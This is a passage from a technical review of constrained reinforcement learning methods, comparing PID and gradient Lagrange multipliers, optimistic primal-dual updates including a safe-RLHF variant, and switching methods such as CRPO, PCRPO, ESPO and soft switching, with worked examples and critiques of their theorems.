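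The integral term adds 0.0025 at every update while the violation lasts, so the proportional term is at most as large as one update of the integral term. In effect, the study compared a fast integral controller with a slow one. The gradient update used a learning rate of 0.035, the same as SafePO's example. At a steady violation of 25, the gradient multiplier therefore moved 350 times as fast as the PID multiplier if it followed the plain formula, or 14 times as fast if it used Adam.

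This probably explains the PointGoal1 result at a limit of 10. The multiplier started at 1, and λ* for that limit was 4.67. With K_I = 0.0001, raising the multiplier to λ* takes a summed violation of 36,700, or an average of 21 at each of the 1,750 updates. The final cost was 17.5 over the limit, so the integral was still rising when training stopped. PID's two largest violations relative to the limit fit the same explanation. They were on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 at a limit of 10, which have the two highest values of λ* in the study.

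The small problem behaves the same way under slow integral control. With α = 0.05, x crosses the limit and is still 0.78 above it 20 time units later.

Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one setting, which they describe as the most common in practice. Leaving out the derivative term may be the most common choice, but these gains are unusually low. FSRL, another library, has default gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1, so its proportional gain is 500 times as large. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains between 0.1 and 1. The study therefore shows that PID with a negligible proportional term is not reliably better than gradient updates, but it does not show how a well-damped controller would have performed.

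### What became of the oscillation finding

In the first version, Spoor and colleagues concluded that gradient updates oscillate and that PID control can reduce this but needs careful tuning. They wrote that PID "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it". OmniSafe's *Case Study* is more favorable to PID. On four tasks, it found that PID markedly reduced the largest violations that PPO-Lagrangian had during training.

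The first version used the same PID gains and gradient learning rate as the revision. If its PID runs were smoother, the slow integral term is a more likely cause than the proportional term, since a slow enough integral controller doesn't oscillate either.

The revision's conclusion covers frontiers and cost limits and doesn't mention oscillation. Its main results can't settle the question of oscillation because they average cost over about the last 88 updates, which hides swings. The published training curves average ten seeds, which also hides swings that occur at different times in different runs. The oscillation finding therefore still rests on the first version and the earlier experiments.

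The first version also reported that gradient updates matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attributed this to training taking different paths when λ can change. In the revision, the gradient update's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 combinations, compared with seven for the fixed multiplier, so the results still support adjusting λ during training.

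### Training to a stricter limit than required

Because individual runs can violate a limit that the average satisfies, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train to a stricter limit than they need. They don't test this, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much performance it would sacrifice.

Setting the training limit below the required limit can sacrifice much more return when final costs vary widely between runs. If final costs are normally distributed around the training limit, that limit must be 1.64 standard deviations below the required one for 95% of runs to meet the requirement. For the gradient update on PointGoal1 with a required limit of 25, the standard deviation is 0.56, so training to about 24 would be enough. Judging by the average slope between the two fixed-multiplier results, this would reduce the return of 23 by about 1. For PID on PointButton1,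 the standard deviation is 8.39, so the training limit would have to fall to about 11. Judging by the gradient update's results at its two limits, this would reduce the return of 5.4 by about 3.7.

A margin works only if the algorithm reaches the limit it trains to. If the required limit on PointGoal1 were 25 and training aimed for 10, the gradient update would end at 9.1, below the required limit, but its return would be 71% lower than when trained to a limit of 25. PID would end at 27.5, above the required limit. The problem with PID here is a consistent excess rather than variation between runs, so the remedy is a faster controller or longer training.

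*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a more extreme case. On a racing task, a PPO-Lagrangian baseline trained to limits of 15, 25 and 35 had nearly the same return at all three, with costs between about 41 and 47. The paper concludes that the baseline has no usable frontier over this range. But each limit had only one million-step run, and a multiplier with too little time to grow would produce the same pattern. *SteinGate* (2026) also reports that PPO and TRPO with multipliers stayed above their cost limit, so slow PID gains are not the only setting where costs consistently exceed the limit.

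When training in a simulator, it may take fewer resources to train several policies to the required limit and keep one that passes a separate test. If each run has an even chance of ending within the limit, four runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one that does. The test needs fresh episodes because picking the run with the lowest measured cost also favors runs whose cost was underestimated by chance.

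## Optimistic primal-dual updates and the policy that training ends with

Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods are about the average of the policies produced during training. People usually deploy the last policy, which can be unsafe even when the average is good if training oscillates. Optimistic updates change the gradient step slightly so that the last policy also converges, at least in problems simple enough for the theory to apply.

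### How violations cancel in an average

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and training alternates between a high-cost policy, with a return of 30 and a cost of 35, and a low-cost policy, with a return of 10 and a cost of 15. An agent that picks one of the two at random before each episode has an expected cost of 25, so it satisfies the constraint. But the high-cost policy exceeds the limit by 10, and if training stops on that policy, the deployed system will exceed it too.

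The theoretical case for averages comes from a standard result about zero-sum games. If both players use learning rules that do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, their average choices approach the solution. Gradient steps are one such rule, and the Lagrangian defines a zero-sum game between the policy and the multiplier. In the undamped linear example, x and λ cycle forever, but their averages are the correct values, 1 and 2.

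The average policy is hard to deploy with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behavior. One would have to store many past policies and draw one at random for each episode, and some episodes would still be reckless.

Regret bounds have the same weakness. Weak regret for the constraint adds up J_C − d over all K training episodes, so negative terms cancel positive ones. Strong regret adds up only the positive terms, like the summed violation. In the example, weak regret is zero after 1,000 episodes, while strong regret is 5,000. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that the algorithms do oscillate, so this cancellation is not just an artifact of loose proofs. Efroni and colleagues had asked in 2020 whether any primal-dual method could keep strong regret growing more slowly than K.

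Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, achieved strong regret of order √K, apart from logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that updates only the multiplier by gradient steps and solves for the policy each time. At that rate, cutting the average violation per episode to a tenth takes 100 times as many episodes. The algorithm was also computationally expensive. The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a guarantee of this kind. It adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier, both with weight τ. With step size η, the multiplier update becomes

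λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d),

with λ kept between zero and a maximum.

The extra terms supply the missing curvature, but they also move the solution. Adding (τ/2)x² − (τ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian of the linear example makes the swings shrink like e^(−τt). But at τ = 0.1, x settles at 1.19 instead of 1, because the λ² term keeps shrinking λ toward zero and only a constant violation of the constraint can offset this. A smaller τ reduces this error but weakens the damping.

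Later work improved the rates. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) used a primal-dual method to achieve strong regret and violation of order √K, the best possible rate. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines regularization with a safety margin that shrinks during training, which keeps the total violation nearly constant as training continues. These guarantees apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, not to neural networks.

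### Twice the current gradient minus the last one

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, took a different remedy from game theory and applied it to CMDPs. An optimistic step replaces the current gradient g_k with

2g_k − g_{k−1} = g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1}).

This is a forecast of the next gradient, on the assumption that it will change by as much as it did last time.

Their test case is the bilinear problem of minimizing xy over x while maximizing it over y. The linear example is the same problem with x − 1 and λ − 2 in place of x and y, as long as λ stays positive. In the table, both runs start at x = 2 and λ = 2, update both variables at the same time, and use a step size of 0.4. The first optimistic step is an ordinary one because there is no earlier gradient. Distance is measured from the solution, x = 1 and λ = 2.

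| Step | Plain x, λ | Distance | Optimistic x, λ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00, 2.40 | 1.08 | 2.00, 2.40 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.84, 2.80 | 1.16 | 1.68, 2.80 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.52, 3.14 | 1.25 | 1.20, 2.94 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.07, 3.34 | 1.35 | 0.76, 2.83 | 0.86 |
| 10 | −0.65, 0.71 | 2.10 | 0.97, 1.56 | 0.44 |

The plain run spirals outward because its gradient is always at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution. Each straight step therefore ends slightly farther from the solution, and the squared distance grows by 16% per step. Once λ reaches zero, the clamp stops the growth but not the cycling. The optimistic correction bends the path inward, and the squared distance eventually shrinks by 20% per step.

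For a small step size η, the shrinking factor is about 1 − η², so optimism provides very little damping. At η = 0.01, halving the distance takes about 14,000 steps.

### An optimistic multiplier is a PI controller

Write Δ_k for the violation J_C − d at update k. An optimistic multiplier step is

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + α(2Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}) = λ_k + αΔ_k + α(Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}).

Adding up all the steps, with the violation before the first one taken as zero, gives

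λ_{k+1} = λ_0 + α × (the sum of all Δ so far) + αΔ_k.

Apart from the clamp at zero, this update is proportional-integral control with K_I = K_P = α. νPI and the controller of Stooke and colleagues let the two gains differ, and useful settings usually make K_P much larger than K_I. For example, a 100-to-1 ratio damped the oscillation on the Doggo button task.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the bilinear problem fails to converge if the multiplier takes optimistic steps but the policy takes plain ones. They suggest this may be connected to PID multipliers' lack of a last-iterate guarantee. But their proof assumes that both variables update at the same time and that the two gains are equal. Under these assumptions, at a step size of 0.4, the squared distance to the solution grows by only about 3% per step, compared with 16% when both take plain steps. Doubling the proportional gain makes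 it shrink by 11% per step. Keeping the gains equal but updating the two variables in turn, as PPO-Lagrangian does, makes it shrink by 16%. The result is therefore a weak argument against controlling the multiplier alone.

### ReLOAD with neural networks

ReLOAD makes both updates optimistic. Its guarantee applies to a CMDP written in terms of the share of time spent on each action, where the Lagrangian is linear in each variable. The policy and the multiplier then converge to a solution for any constant learning rate below ½, provided costs are scaled so that the gradients don't change too quickly. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate for this case. Müller and colleagues object that the analyzed algorithm can't be implemented efficiently.

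Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for neural networks. With neural networks, the previous gradient also comes from a different batch, so subtracting it mixes a change in the policy with a change in the data. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous network and evaluates both networks on the current batch. On a task where a simulated arm must reach a target under a speed limit, this gave a return of 962, compared with 45 from reusing the stored gradient from the old batch.

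In a small test, one action gave both a reward and a cost of 1, the other gave neither, and the agent was allowed to take the first action at most half the time. When the agent used a table of values instead of a network, ordinary updates converged only when averaged over training, while ReLOAD's last policy converged. With a network, ReLOAD still damped the oscillations but left some noise, and averaging the ordinary agent's parameters no longer worked.

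The larger experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies. Moskovitz and colleagues chose five combinations of task and limit that made ordinary agents oscillate. They found that limits near the lowest or highest possible cost rarely cause oscillation, because the multiplier then moves in only one direction.

In one task, a two-legged walker had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The agent with an ordinary multiplier typically ended training either lying on the ground, which met the limit but earned little reward, or walking upright and exceeding the limit. With ReLOAD, the walker learned to move forward on its knees. The ordinary agent's learning curve looked stable when averaged over several seeds, although single runs swung between lying down and walking upright.

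The table gives the return on each task, with the size of the violation in brackets, averaged over eight seeds.

| Task and limited quantity | Gradient multiplier | PID multiplier | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 361 (5.5) | 463 (49) | 592 (39) |
| Reacher arm, speed | 450 (117) | 440 (98) | 962 (210) |
| Walker, speed | 441 (151) | 544 (150) | 569 (153) |
| Quadruped, torque | 567 (558) | 655 (603) | 768 (615) |
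| Humanoid, height | 686 (577) | 538 (484) | 650 (521) |

Moskovitz and colleagues rank the methods by return minus the violation times an estimate of λ*. ReLOAD has the best score on all five tasks, but on four of them it violates the limit by more than the gradient multiplier does. On the reacher task, the estimated λ* is only about 0.11, so ReLOAD's 92 extra units of violation lower its score by just 10 points. On the humanoid and speed-limited walker tasks, its lead over the next best method is smaller than the standard error. These results are good evidence that optimism helps an agent combine two conflicting goals, but they don't show that it keeps the agent closer to the limit.

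The PID comparison may also be unfair. The paper lists a K_P of 0.95 and a K_D of 0.9 and attributes them to Stooke and colleagues, but in their work 0.95 was the coefficient for smoothing the proportional term. Fixing the multiplier at the average value the ordinary agents had learned didn't solve the problem either, and it gave a return of zero on the humanoid task.

### Optimistic updates for language models

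Companies normally release the last iterate of a language model's training, or one close to it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) therefore applies optimistic updates to RLHF. Training maximizes the model's helpfulness score minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, subject to an average safety score of at least zero.

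In each iteration, the algorithm first predicts the next policy and multiplier, using the predictions from the previous iteration. It then goes back to its starting point and takes the actual step, updating the policy against the predicted multiplier and the multiplier against the predicted policy.

Li and colleagues motivate the method with the bilinear problem, which has no curvature. In RLHF, the KL penalty adds some curvature and damps the updates. Their toy problem includes this penalty. The model chooses between two responses and may give the more helpful one a probability of at most 0.3. The reference model already gives that response 0.3, β is 0.05, and λ* is 1. With step sizes of 0.6, optimistic updates converged but plain ones did not.

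The swings grow mainly because the steps are too large. Near the solution, if the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously with step size h, each step multiplies the square of the swings by about 1 − 0.05h + 0.21h². At h = 0.6 this factor is 1.046, so the swings grow, but for any h below about 0.24 they shrink. Even at h = 0.6, plain updates converge near the solution if the multiplier updates after the policy, as in the general framework that Li and colleagues describe.

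### The last-iterate theorem

The main theorem treats the policy as a free choice of probabilities, not as a network. It has three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- All scores lie between −R and R.
- The reference model gives every response a probability of at least some p_min above zero.

The theorem then says that

KL(π* ‖ π_t) + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ C·ρ^(t−1),

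where π* is the best policy and C depends on the starting point. For one constraint and the recommended step sizes, ρ is the larger of 3R/(3R + β) and 50/63. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, ρ is 0.984, so the bound halves every 42 iterations. With R = 10, it halves every 416.

A change of units in the toy problem shows that this rate can't be right in general. Dividing the safety scores by 1,000, to −0.0007 and 0.0003, leaves the best policy unchanged and R still at 1, because of the helpfulness score, but raises λ* from 1 to 1,000. At the recommended step size of 1/3, a multiplier starting from zero can rise by at most 0.23 in 1,000 iterations, but under the theorem it should be within 0.3 of 1,000 by then.

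The error comes from an inequality in the proof that is valid when a constant δ is at least 1 but fails at 3/4, the value the proof uses. The last iterate may still converge, since optimistic methods do so on a wide class of similar problems. But the speed of convergence has to depend on how much the safety score responds to changes in the policy, and the stated ρ doesn't include that.

### From probabilities to network parameters

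For neural networks, Li and colleagues claim only that training reaches a neighborhood of the solution. The bound on the neighborhood's size contains a term proportional to ε/p_min², where ε is the error in each parameter update compared with an exact update.

This makes the bound useless for language models, because p_min applies to whole responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10^−100, so the bound multiplies ε by about 10^200. The proof also assumes that the set of policies the network can represent is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of any two of its policies. This is generally false for neural networks.

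### The 7B experiment

Li and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that updates its multiplier by gradient steps. The dataset had about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. They set the learning rates of the policy and value networks to 0.00005 and the multiplier's step size to 0.5, choosing large values to make the ordinary method unstable. The multiplier step applies to log λ, so a steady violation of 1 would multiply λ by about 1.65 at every update.

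The optimistic run ended within the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary primal-dual run ended with worse safety. On the test prompts, the optimistic model also scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. The results appear only as plots, and the scores come from the same reward and cost models used in training.

The experiment is also only a partial test of the algorithm. The policy used standard PPO updates, and the paper describes the 2g_k − g_{k−1} correction only for the multiplier. The experiment therefore tested something close to a PI controller with equal gains, acting on log λ. Optimism has the most effect at large step sizes, because its damping weakens as the step size shrinks. The paper doesn't report a comparison at ordinary step sizes or against a PI multiplier with a larger proportional gain.

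## Switching between reward and cost updates in CRPO and its smoothed variants

Switching methods have no multiplier, so they avoid its lag, and each update depends only on the current cost. Training raises reward when cost is within the limit and lowers cost when it isn't. The policy never overshoots by much, but it keeps crossing the limit throughout training.

### One update of CRPO

The best-known switching method is constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in *CRPO* (2021). "Rectified" here means that cost steps steer the policy back toward the allowed set, whereas in RePO, a method for language models, it means counting only the positive part of each response's cost. Each update of CRPO has three stages:

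1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected return and each of its expected costs.
2. If every estimated cost is at most its limit plus a small tolerance, add the policy to a list of accepted policies and take one step that raises reward.
3. Otherwise, choose any cost that is over its threshold and take one step that lowers it, ignoring reward and the other costs.

With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 0.5, CRPO takes a reward step when the estimated cost is 25.3 and a cost step when it is 25.6. It can use any policy-gradient method for these steps, including PPO and TRPO. Xu and colleagues argue that CRPO learns faster because it returns to reward updates as soon as the constraint is met, while a multiplier takes time to fall. CRPO also has no learning rate for λ to tune.

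### A guarantee for the accepted policies

When training ends, the theoretical version of the algorithm outputs a policy drawn at random from the accepted list. If the policy is a table of probabilities, both its shortfall in return and its constraint violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Each update also needs about T steps of policy evaluation, so reducing both tenfold takes 100 times as many updates and 10,000 times as many evaluation steps.

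A second theorem, for a two-layer neural network, gives the same rate plus an error proportional to m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width. Halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. For comparison, Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 primal-dual method whose violation shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many updates.

The guarantee on violation follows almost directly from the definition of the list. An accepted policy can exceed the limit by at most the tolerance plus the error in the cost estimate, and the theorem sets the tolerance in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee that accepted policies also earn a good return is harder to prove. The proof tracks the KL divergence between the best allowed policy and the current one. A cost step reduces this distance, apart from a small error, because the best allowed policy has a lower cost than the current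 one. A reward step reduces it whenever the current policy earns less than the best allowed one. Since the distance is finite at the start, training can't consist almost entirely of cost steps, and the accepted policies can't earn much less than the best allowed policy on average.

None of this applies to the last iterate, which a reward step may have just pushed over the cost limit. Deploying the most recent accepted policy would be safer than deploying the last iterate, although the theorem covers a policy chosen at random from the accepted ones, not the most recent one.

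### Cartpole, Acrobot and later benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small tasks, each with two costs. In Cartpole, a cart earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole from falling, for up to 200 steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in any of five narrow strips of track, and the other counts the steps when the pole tilts by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, a two-link arm earns reward when its tip is at a set height, and both costs penalize applying torque in one direction while a link swings anticlockwise.

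The experiments compared CRPO, with a tolerance of 0.5, against TRPO without constraints and TRPO with gradient-updated multipliers. Each curve averaged ten seeds. The multipliers' learning rate needed separate tuning on each task, and the best value was 0.005 on Cartpole and 0.0005 on Acrobot. CRPO's costs fell below their limits sooner than the multiplier method's and then stayed almost exactly at the limits. The multiplier method eventually met the limits too, but it enforced them too strictly at some times and too loosely at others, and it earned less reward.

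These results are good evidence that switching uses the whole cost budget, but they don't rule out chattering, because averaging over seeds can hide it. The baseline also used plain integral control, the multiplier rule most prone to oscillation.

In a test on Acrobot, tolerances from 0.5 to 10 gave almost the same learning curves, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the tolerance needs little tuning. But CRPO switches to reducing cost only when cost exceeds the limit plus the tolerance, so a tolerance of 10 should let cost settle 9.5 higher than a tolerance of 0.5. Since the curves barely differ, 9.5 is probably small compared with the costs on this task. Under Safety Gym's limit of 25, a tolerance of 10 would matter a great deal, because it would raise the threshold to 35.

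Later results are less favorable. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built from operations-research problems, CRPO was the best method once, and in one environment no other method beat it on both reward and cost. But CRPO met the constraints only moderately often, and its results varied more than those of trust-region methods such as CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. *SafeOR-Gym* attributes the variation partly to the switching. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that methods such as PPO-Lagrangian generally outperform CRPO on OmniSafe's tasks.

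### Chattering in the small problem

Apply the same rule to the small problem, with a step size of 0.1 and no tolerance. If x is at most 1, a reward step adds 0.1 × (3 − x). If x is above 1, a cost step subtracts 0.1, because the slope of the cost is 1. Starting from 0, x goes through

0, 0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03, 0.93, 1.14, 1.04, 0.94, 1.14, …

and approaches a cycle of three values: 1, 1.2 and 1.1. Near the limit, a reward step raises x by about 0.2 and a cost step lowers it by 0.1, so every reward step needs two cost steps to undo it. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps is the slope of the reward divided by the slope of the cost, which at the solution is λ* = 2. Switching therefore gives cost the correct weight on average without ever computing a multiplier.

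In general, the share of cost steps is λ*/(1 + λ*), which is two thirds here. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) derives the same share informally by treating switching as a random choice between the two gradients. The formula assumes that reward and cost steps use the same learning rate. TRPO instead limits how far each update moves the policy, which can make reward and cost steps equally long. In the small problem, half of the steps near the cost limit would then be cost steps, regardless of λ*.

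The cycle matches the description of chattering at the start. The peak excess is only 0.2, compared with 1.09 for a gradient-updated multiplier with α = 1, but x is over the limit at two thirds of the steps, and the violations never stop. The average excess is 0.1, so after 200 steps (20 units of time) the total is about 2, as much as the PI controller with α = β = 1 accumulates in its whole run. The accepted values of x approach 1, the correct answer, so a theorem about accepted policies can hold even when most of the policies violate the limit.

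Smaller steps reduce the size of the violations but not their frequency. With a step size of 0.01, the cycle becomes 1, 1.02 and 1.01, and the violation rate is still two thirds. Reaching the limit from x = 0 takes 41 steps instead of 4. One could also move the threshold inside the limit. If the algorithm takes reward steps only when x is at most 7/9, a reward step can raise x to at most 1, so x never exceeds the limit. It then moves between about 0.68 and 1, which gives up some reward.

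### What noisy cost estimates change

When the cost estimate is noisy, the algorithm sometimes takes a reward step even though the true cost is over the limit, or a cost step when it isn't. The policy can then drift much further than one step to either side of the limit before the errors average out.

Noise also shifts the cost at which the policy settles. The policy still stays in place only when cost steps make up a share λ*/(1 + λ*) of all steps. If the steps are small compared with the noise, it therefore settles where the noisy check fails that often. At λ* = 2, the check must fail two thirds of the time, which with normally distributed errors happens 0.43 standard errors above the limit. At λ* = ½, it must fail one third of the time, so the policy settles the same distance below the limit. With a standard error of 5, the shift is about 2.2, so a limit of 25 would in effect become 27.2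 or 22.8.

Some policies also get onto the accepted list only because a batch underestimates their cost. Larger batches reduce all of these effects but use more data per update.

### A band around the limit in PCRPO

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) points out that CRPO moves back and forth near the cost limit because its reward and cost steps partly undo each other. The paper's method, projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO), puts a band around the limit. Like CRPO, it takes cost steps when the cost is above the band and reward steps when the cost is below it. Inside the band, every step combines the two.

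Write g_r for the direction that raises reward fastest and g_c for the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle θ between them is at most 90°, PCRPO follows their average. If it is larger, the directions conflict, and PCRPO first removes from each one the part that works against the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c/‖g_c‖²)g_c and g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_c·g_r/‖g_r‖²)g_r.

It then follows the average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺. Suppose the policy has two parameters, the cost equals the first parameter, and g_r is (2, 1), so g_c is (−1, 0). At a learning rate of 1, a step along g_r alone would raise cost by 2, and a step along the plain average of g_r and g_c, (0.5, 0.5), would raise it by 0.5. The projected directions g_r⁺ and g_c⁺ are (0, 1) and (−0.2, 0.4). Their average, (−0.1, 0.7), lowers cost by 0.1 and raises reward by 0.5.

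To a first approximation, a projected step improves both reward and cost by amounts proportional to sin²θ, which is 0.75 at 120° but only 0.03 at 170°. At 180° both projected directions are zero, so the policy stops moving.

If the limit binds at the best allowed policy, the reward and cost update directions are exactly opposed there, so PCRPO can stop at that policy without chattering. It can also stop anywhere else in the band where the directions are exactly opposed. The small problem has only one variable, so they are opposed everywhere, and x stops changing as soon as it enters the band. It stops at 1.03 with a band from 0.9 to 1.1, and at 0.81 with a band from 0.8 to 1.2. PCRPO thus replaces chattering with a steady error, which can be a violation or overconservatism. The width of the band limits the size of this error.

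The theory doesn't show where training ends up. Gu, Sel and colleagues prove that each combined step improves performance, but they define performance as reward minus cost with equal weights, not as reward subject to a cost limit. Their proof also excludes the case where the reward and cost updates point in exactly opposite directions (180° apart), as they do at the solution when the limit binds.

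The PCRPO paper introduced Safety-MuJoCo, simulated robot tasks in which cost can include energy use and falls as well as speed. PCRPO had higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on a walking task with a limit of 40 and a standing-up task with a limit of 1,200. The most informative test varied the width of the band around the limit on the walking task. With a fixed band of 20 on either side, cost converged to the boundary of the band. When the band narrowed during training, cost converged to the limit and reward stayed good. This fits the small problem, in which only a narrow band guarantees a small error.

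However, the rule for narrowing the band may not work as the paper describes. The text describes the width decreasing to zero, but the printed algorithm subtracts 1/T of the current width at each of T updates. That leaves about 37% of the original width, so a band that starts at 20 would end at about 7.4.

### Changing the batch size in ESPO

Efficient Safe Policy Optimization (ESPO), by Gu, Shi and colleagues, keeps PCRPO's band and adjusts the batch size, using more samples when the reward and cost directions conflict and fewer when they don't. The larger batches reduce noise when cost is close to the limit, where an error in the estimate is more likely to cause the wrong kind of step.

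They counted the updates of each kind in 500 updates on the standing-up task.

| Method | Reward only | Reward and cost together | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 178 | – | 322 |
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |

ESPO optimized reward, at least in part, in 99.4% of its updates, compared with 35.6% for CRPO. Training enforced the constraint only after the first 40 updates. If those 40 count as reward steps, 70% of CRPO's later updates were cost steps. This could be due to chattering, or to a long run of cost steps that brought cost back under the limit after the unconstrained start. Counting how often cost crossed the limit would distinguish the two explanations.

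Gu, Shi and colleagues also prove that once ESPO falls below the top of the band, it stays there, given suitable weights for the two directions at each step. Their convergence theorem gives the same 1/√T rate as CRPO's and, like CRPO's, applies to a randomly chosen policy. They note that in practice ESPO returns the last policy. This is less risky than with CRPO, because the last step is less likely to be a pure reward step taken right at the limit.

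ESPO used 5.1 to 6.2 million samples on three Safety-MuJoCo tasks, while CRPO and PCRPO used 8 million. On two OmniSafe tasks, it used 7.3 and 7.6 million, while the baselines used 10 million. These are reductions of 22.5% to 36%. The paper reports that ESPO also stayed within the limits and generally earned at least as much reward.

On the standing-up task, ESPO saved about 2.4 million of its 2.9 million samples in the 301 updates that involved only reward or only cost. A full batch had 16,000 samples, and ESPO halved it whenever there was no conflict. It never enlarged a batch on this task because the setting for enlargement was zero. Using smaller batches away from the limit would have saved the same 2.4 million samples without comparing gradients to detect conflict.

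### Soft switching

A different remedy is to change the weight on cost gradually as cost approaches the limit. The soft switching rule of Upadhyay and colleagues follows

(1 − w) × (the reward direction) + w × (the cost direction),

where w depends on the current cost. With zero tolerance, their main version is

w = 1 + β(J_C − d), kept between 0 and 1.

So w is 0 when the cost is more than 1/β below the limit, and it rises linearly to 1 as the cost reaches the limit. A higher β makes the switch more abrupt.

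In the small problem, x stops moving about 1/(3β) inside the limit. At that point w is about 2/3, which is also the share of cost steps under hard switching. The table compares the rules, all starting from x = 0.

| Rule | Step size | Peak excess | Where x ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switching | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1, 1.2 and 1.1 in turn |
| Hard switching | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1, 1.02 and 1.01 in turn |
| PCRPO, band 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
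| PCRPO, band 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.1 | none | 0.81 |
| Soft switching, β = 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Soft switching, β = 1 | 0.1 | none | 0.70 |

Soft switching removes the chattering but makes the policy somewhat overconservative, which lowers the reward by 0.13 at β = 5 and by 0.65 at β = 1. Raising β sharpens the switch and reduces this loss, but at a step size of 0.1 the chattering returns once β exceeds about 6.4, so a sharper switch needs smaller steps.

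Noisy cost estimates also soften a hard switch on average, because the probability of a cost step rises gradually with the true cost instead of jumping from 0 to 1. However, a deliberately soft switch makes each step a suitable mixture of reward and cost updates, whereas noise mixes them only across steps.

Upadhyay and colleagues also explain why hard switching doesn't converge faster when the objective is smooth. Gradient descent on a smooth, convex function without constraints needs on the order of 1/ε steps to get within ε of the best value. Their bound for hard switching is on the order of 1/ε² even when the objective and the constraint are both smooth. They argue that this slower rate is inherent, because the rule resembles gradient descent on a penalty with a kink at the limit. With several variables, soft switching can also make the policy circle the solution, much as x and λ do in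 the linear example. This rotation appears when the reward and cost gradients lie along different lines, and it gets stronger as β rises.

Their experiments used random convex quadratic functions of ten variables, not reinforcement learning. A sharper switch did increase oscillations near the limit. They also fitted a power law, t^(−a), to the decline of the last iterate's objective and constraint values over t steps. With hard switching, the exponent a was 1.8 for the objective and 6.7 for the constraint; with soft switching, it was 4.5 and 10. Hard switching was slower because it needed smaller steps to avoid large oscillations.

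These figures support only limited conclusions about safety training. The exponents measure convergence speed, not final accuracy. These tests used β = 1, which converges quickly in the small problem but stops 0.30 inside the limit. The theorem requires a much sharper switch, β = 2/ε, and covers a weighted average of the iterates, not the last one.

Optimism, which helps primal-dual methods, can also help here. Upadhyay and colleagues propose a version that evaluates the update direction at the point where the step will land. If that point exists at every step and β can stay constant, the number of steps falls to the order of 1/ε. With the β that the proof requires, it is still on the order of 1/ε². Finding the landing point requires solving an equation at every step, so they tested an approximation that keeps the current w. This approximation had exponents of 6.8 and 7.4.

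### A boundary layer in sliding-mode control

Control engineers know chattering from sliding-mode control, which uses an abrupt switch to drive a system onto a surface and hold it there. *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (Kamal, Diana and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to optimization with equality constraints. Its method uses a multiplier but computes it from the current state instead of accumulating violations. One part of the multiplier cancels the objective's effect on the constraint. The other part pushes the system toward the constraint with fixed strength K and changes sign when the system crosses it.

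If we treat the constraint in the small problem as x = 1, the multiplier λ is (3 − x) + K above the limit and (3 − x) − K below it. Substituting this into x′ = 3 − x − λ shows that x moves toward 1 at a constant speed K. With K = 1, x reaches 1 after exactly one unit of time, whereas most multiplier methods only approach it.

This no longer holds with discrete steps. With a step length of h, x moves by hK each time and generally jumps over the limit, so it chatters with an amplitude proportional to hK. The usual remedy is a boundary layer, in which the push within a distance ε of the constraint becomes K × (distance)/ε and so fades to zero at the constraint. Kamal and colleagues recommend an ε of at least hK, and a larger one when measurements are noisy, but note that the layer leaves a steady error proportional to ε.

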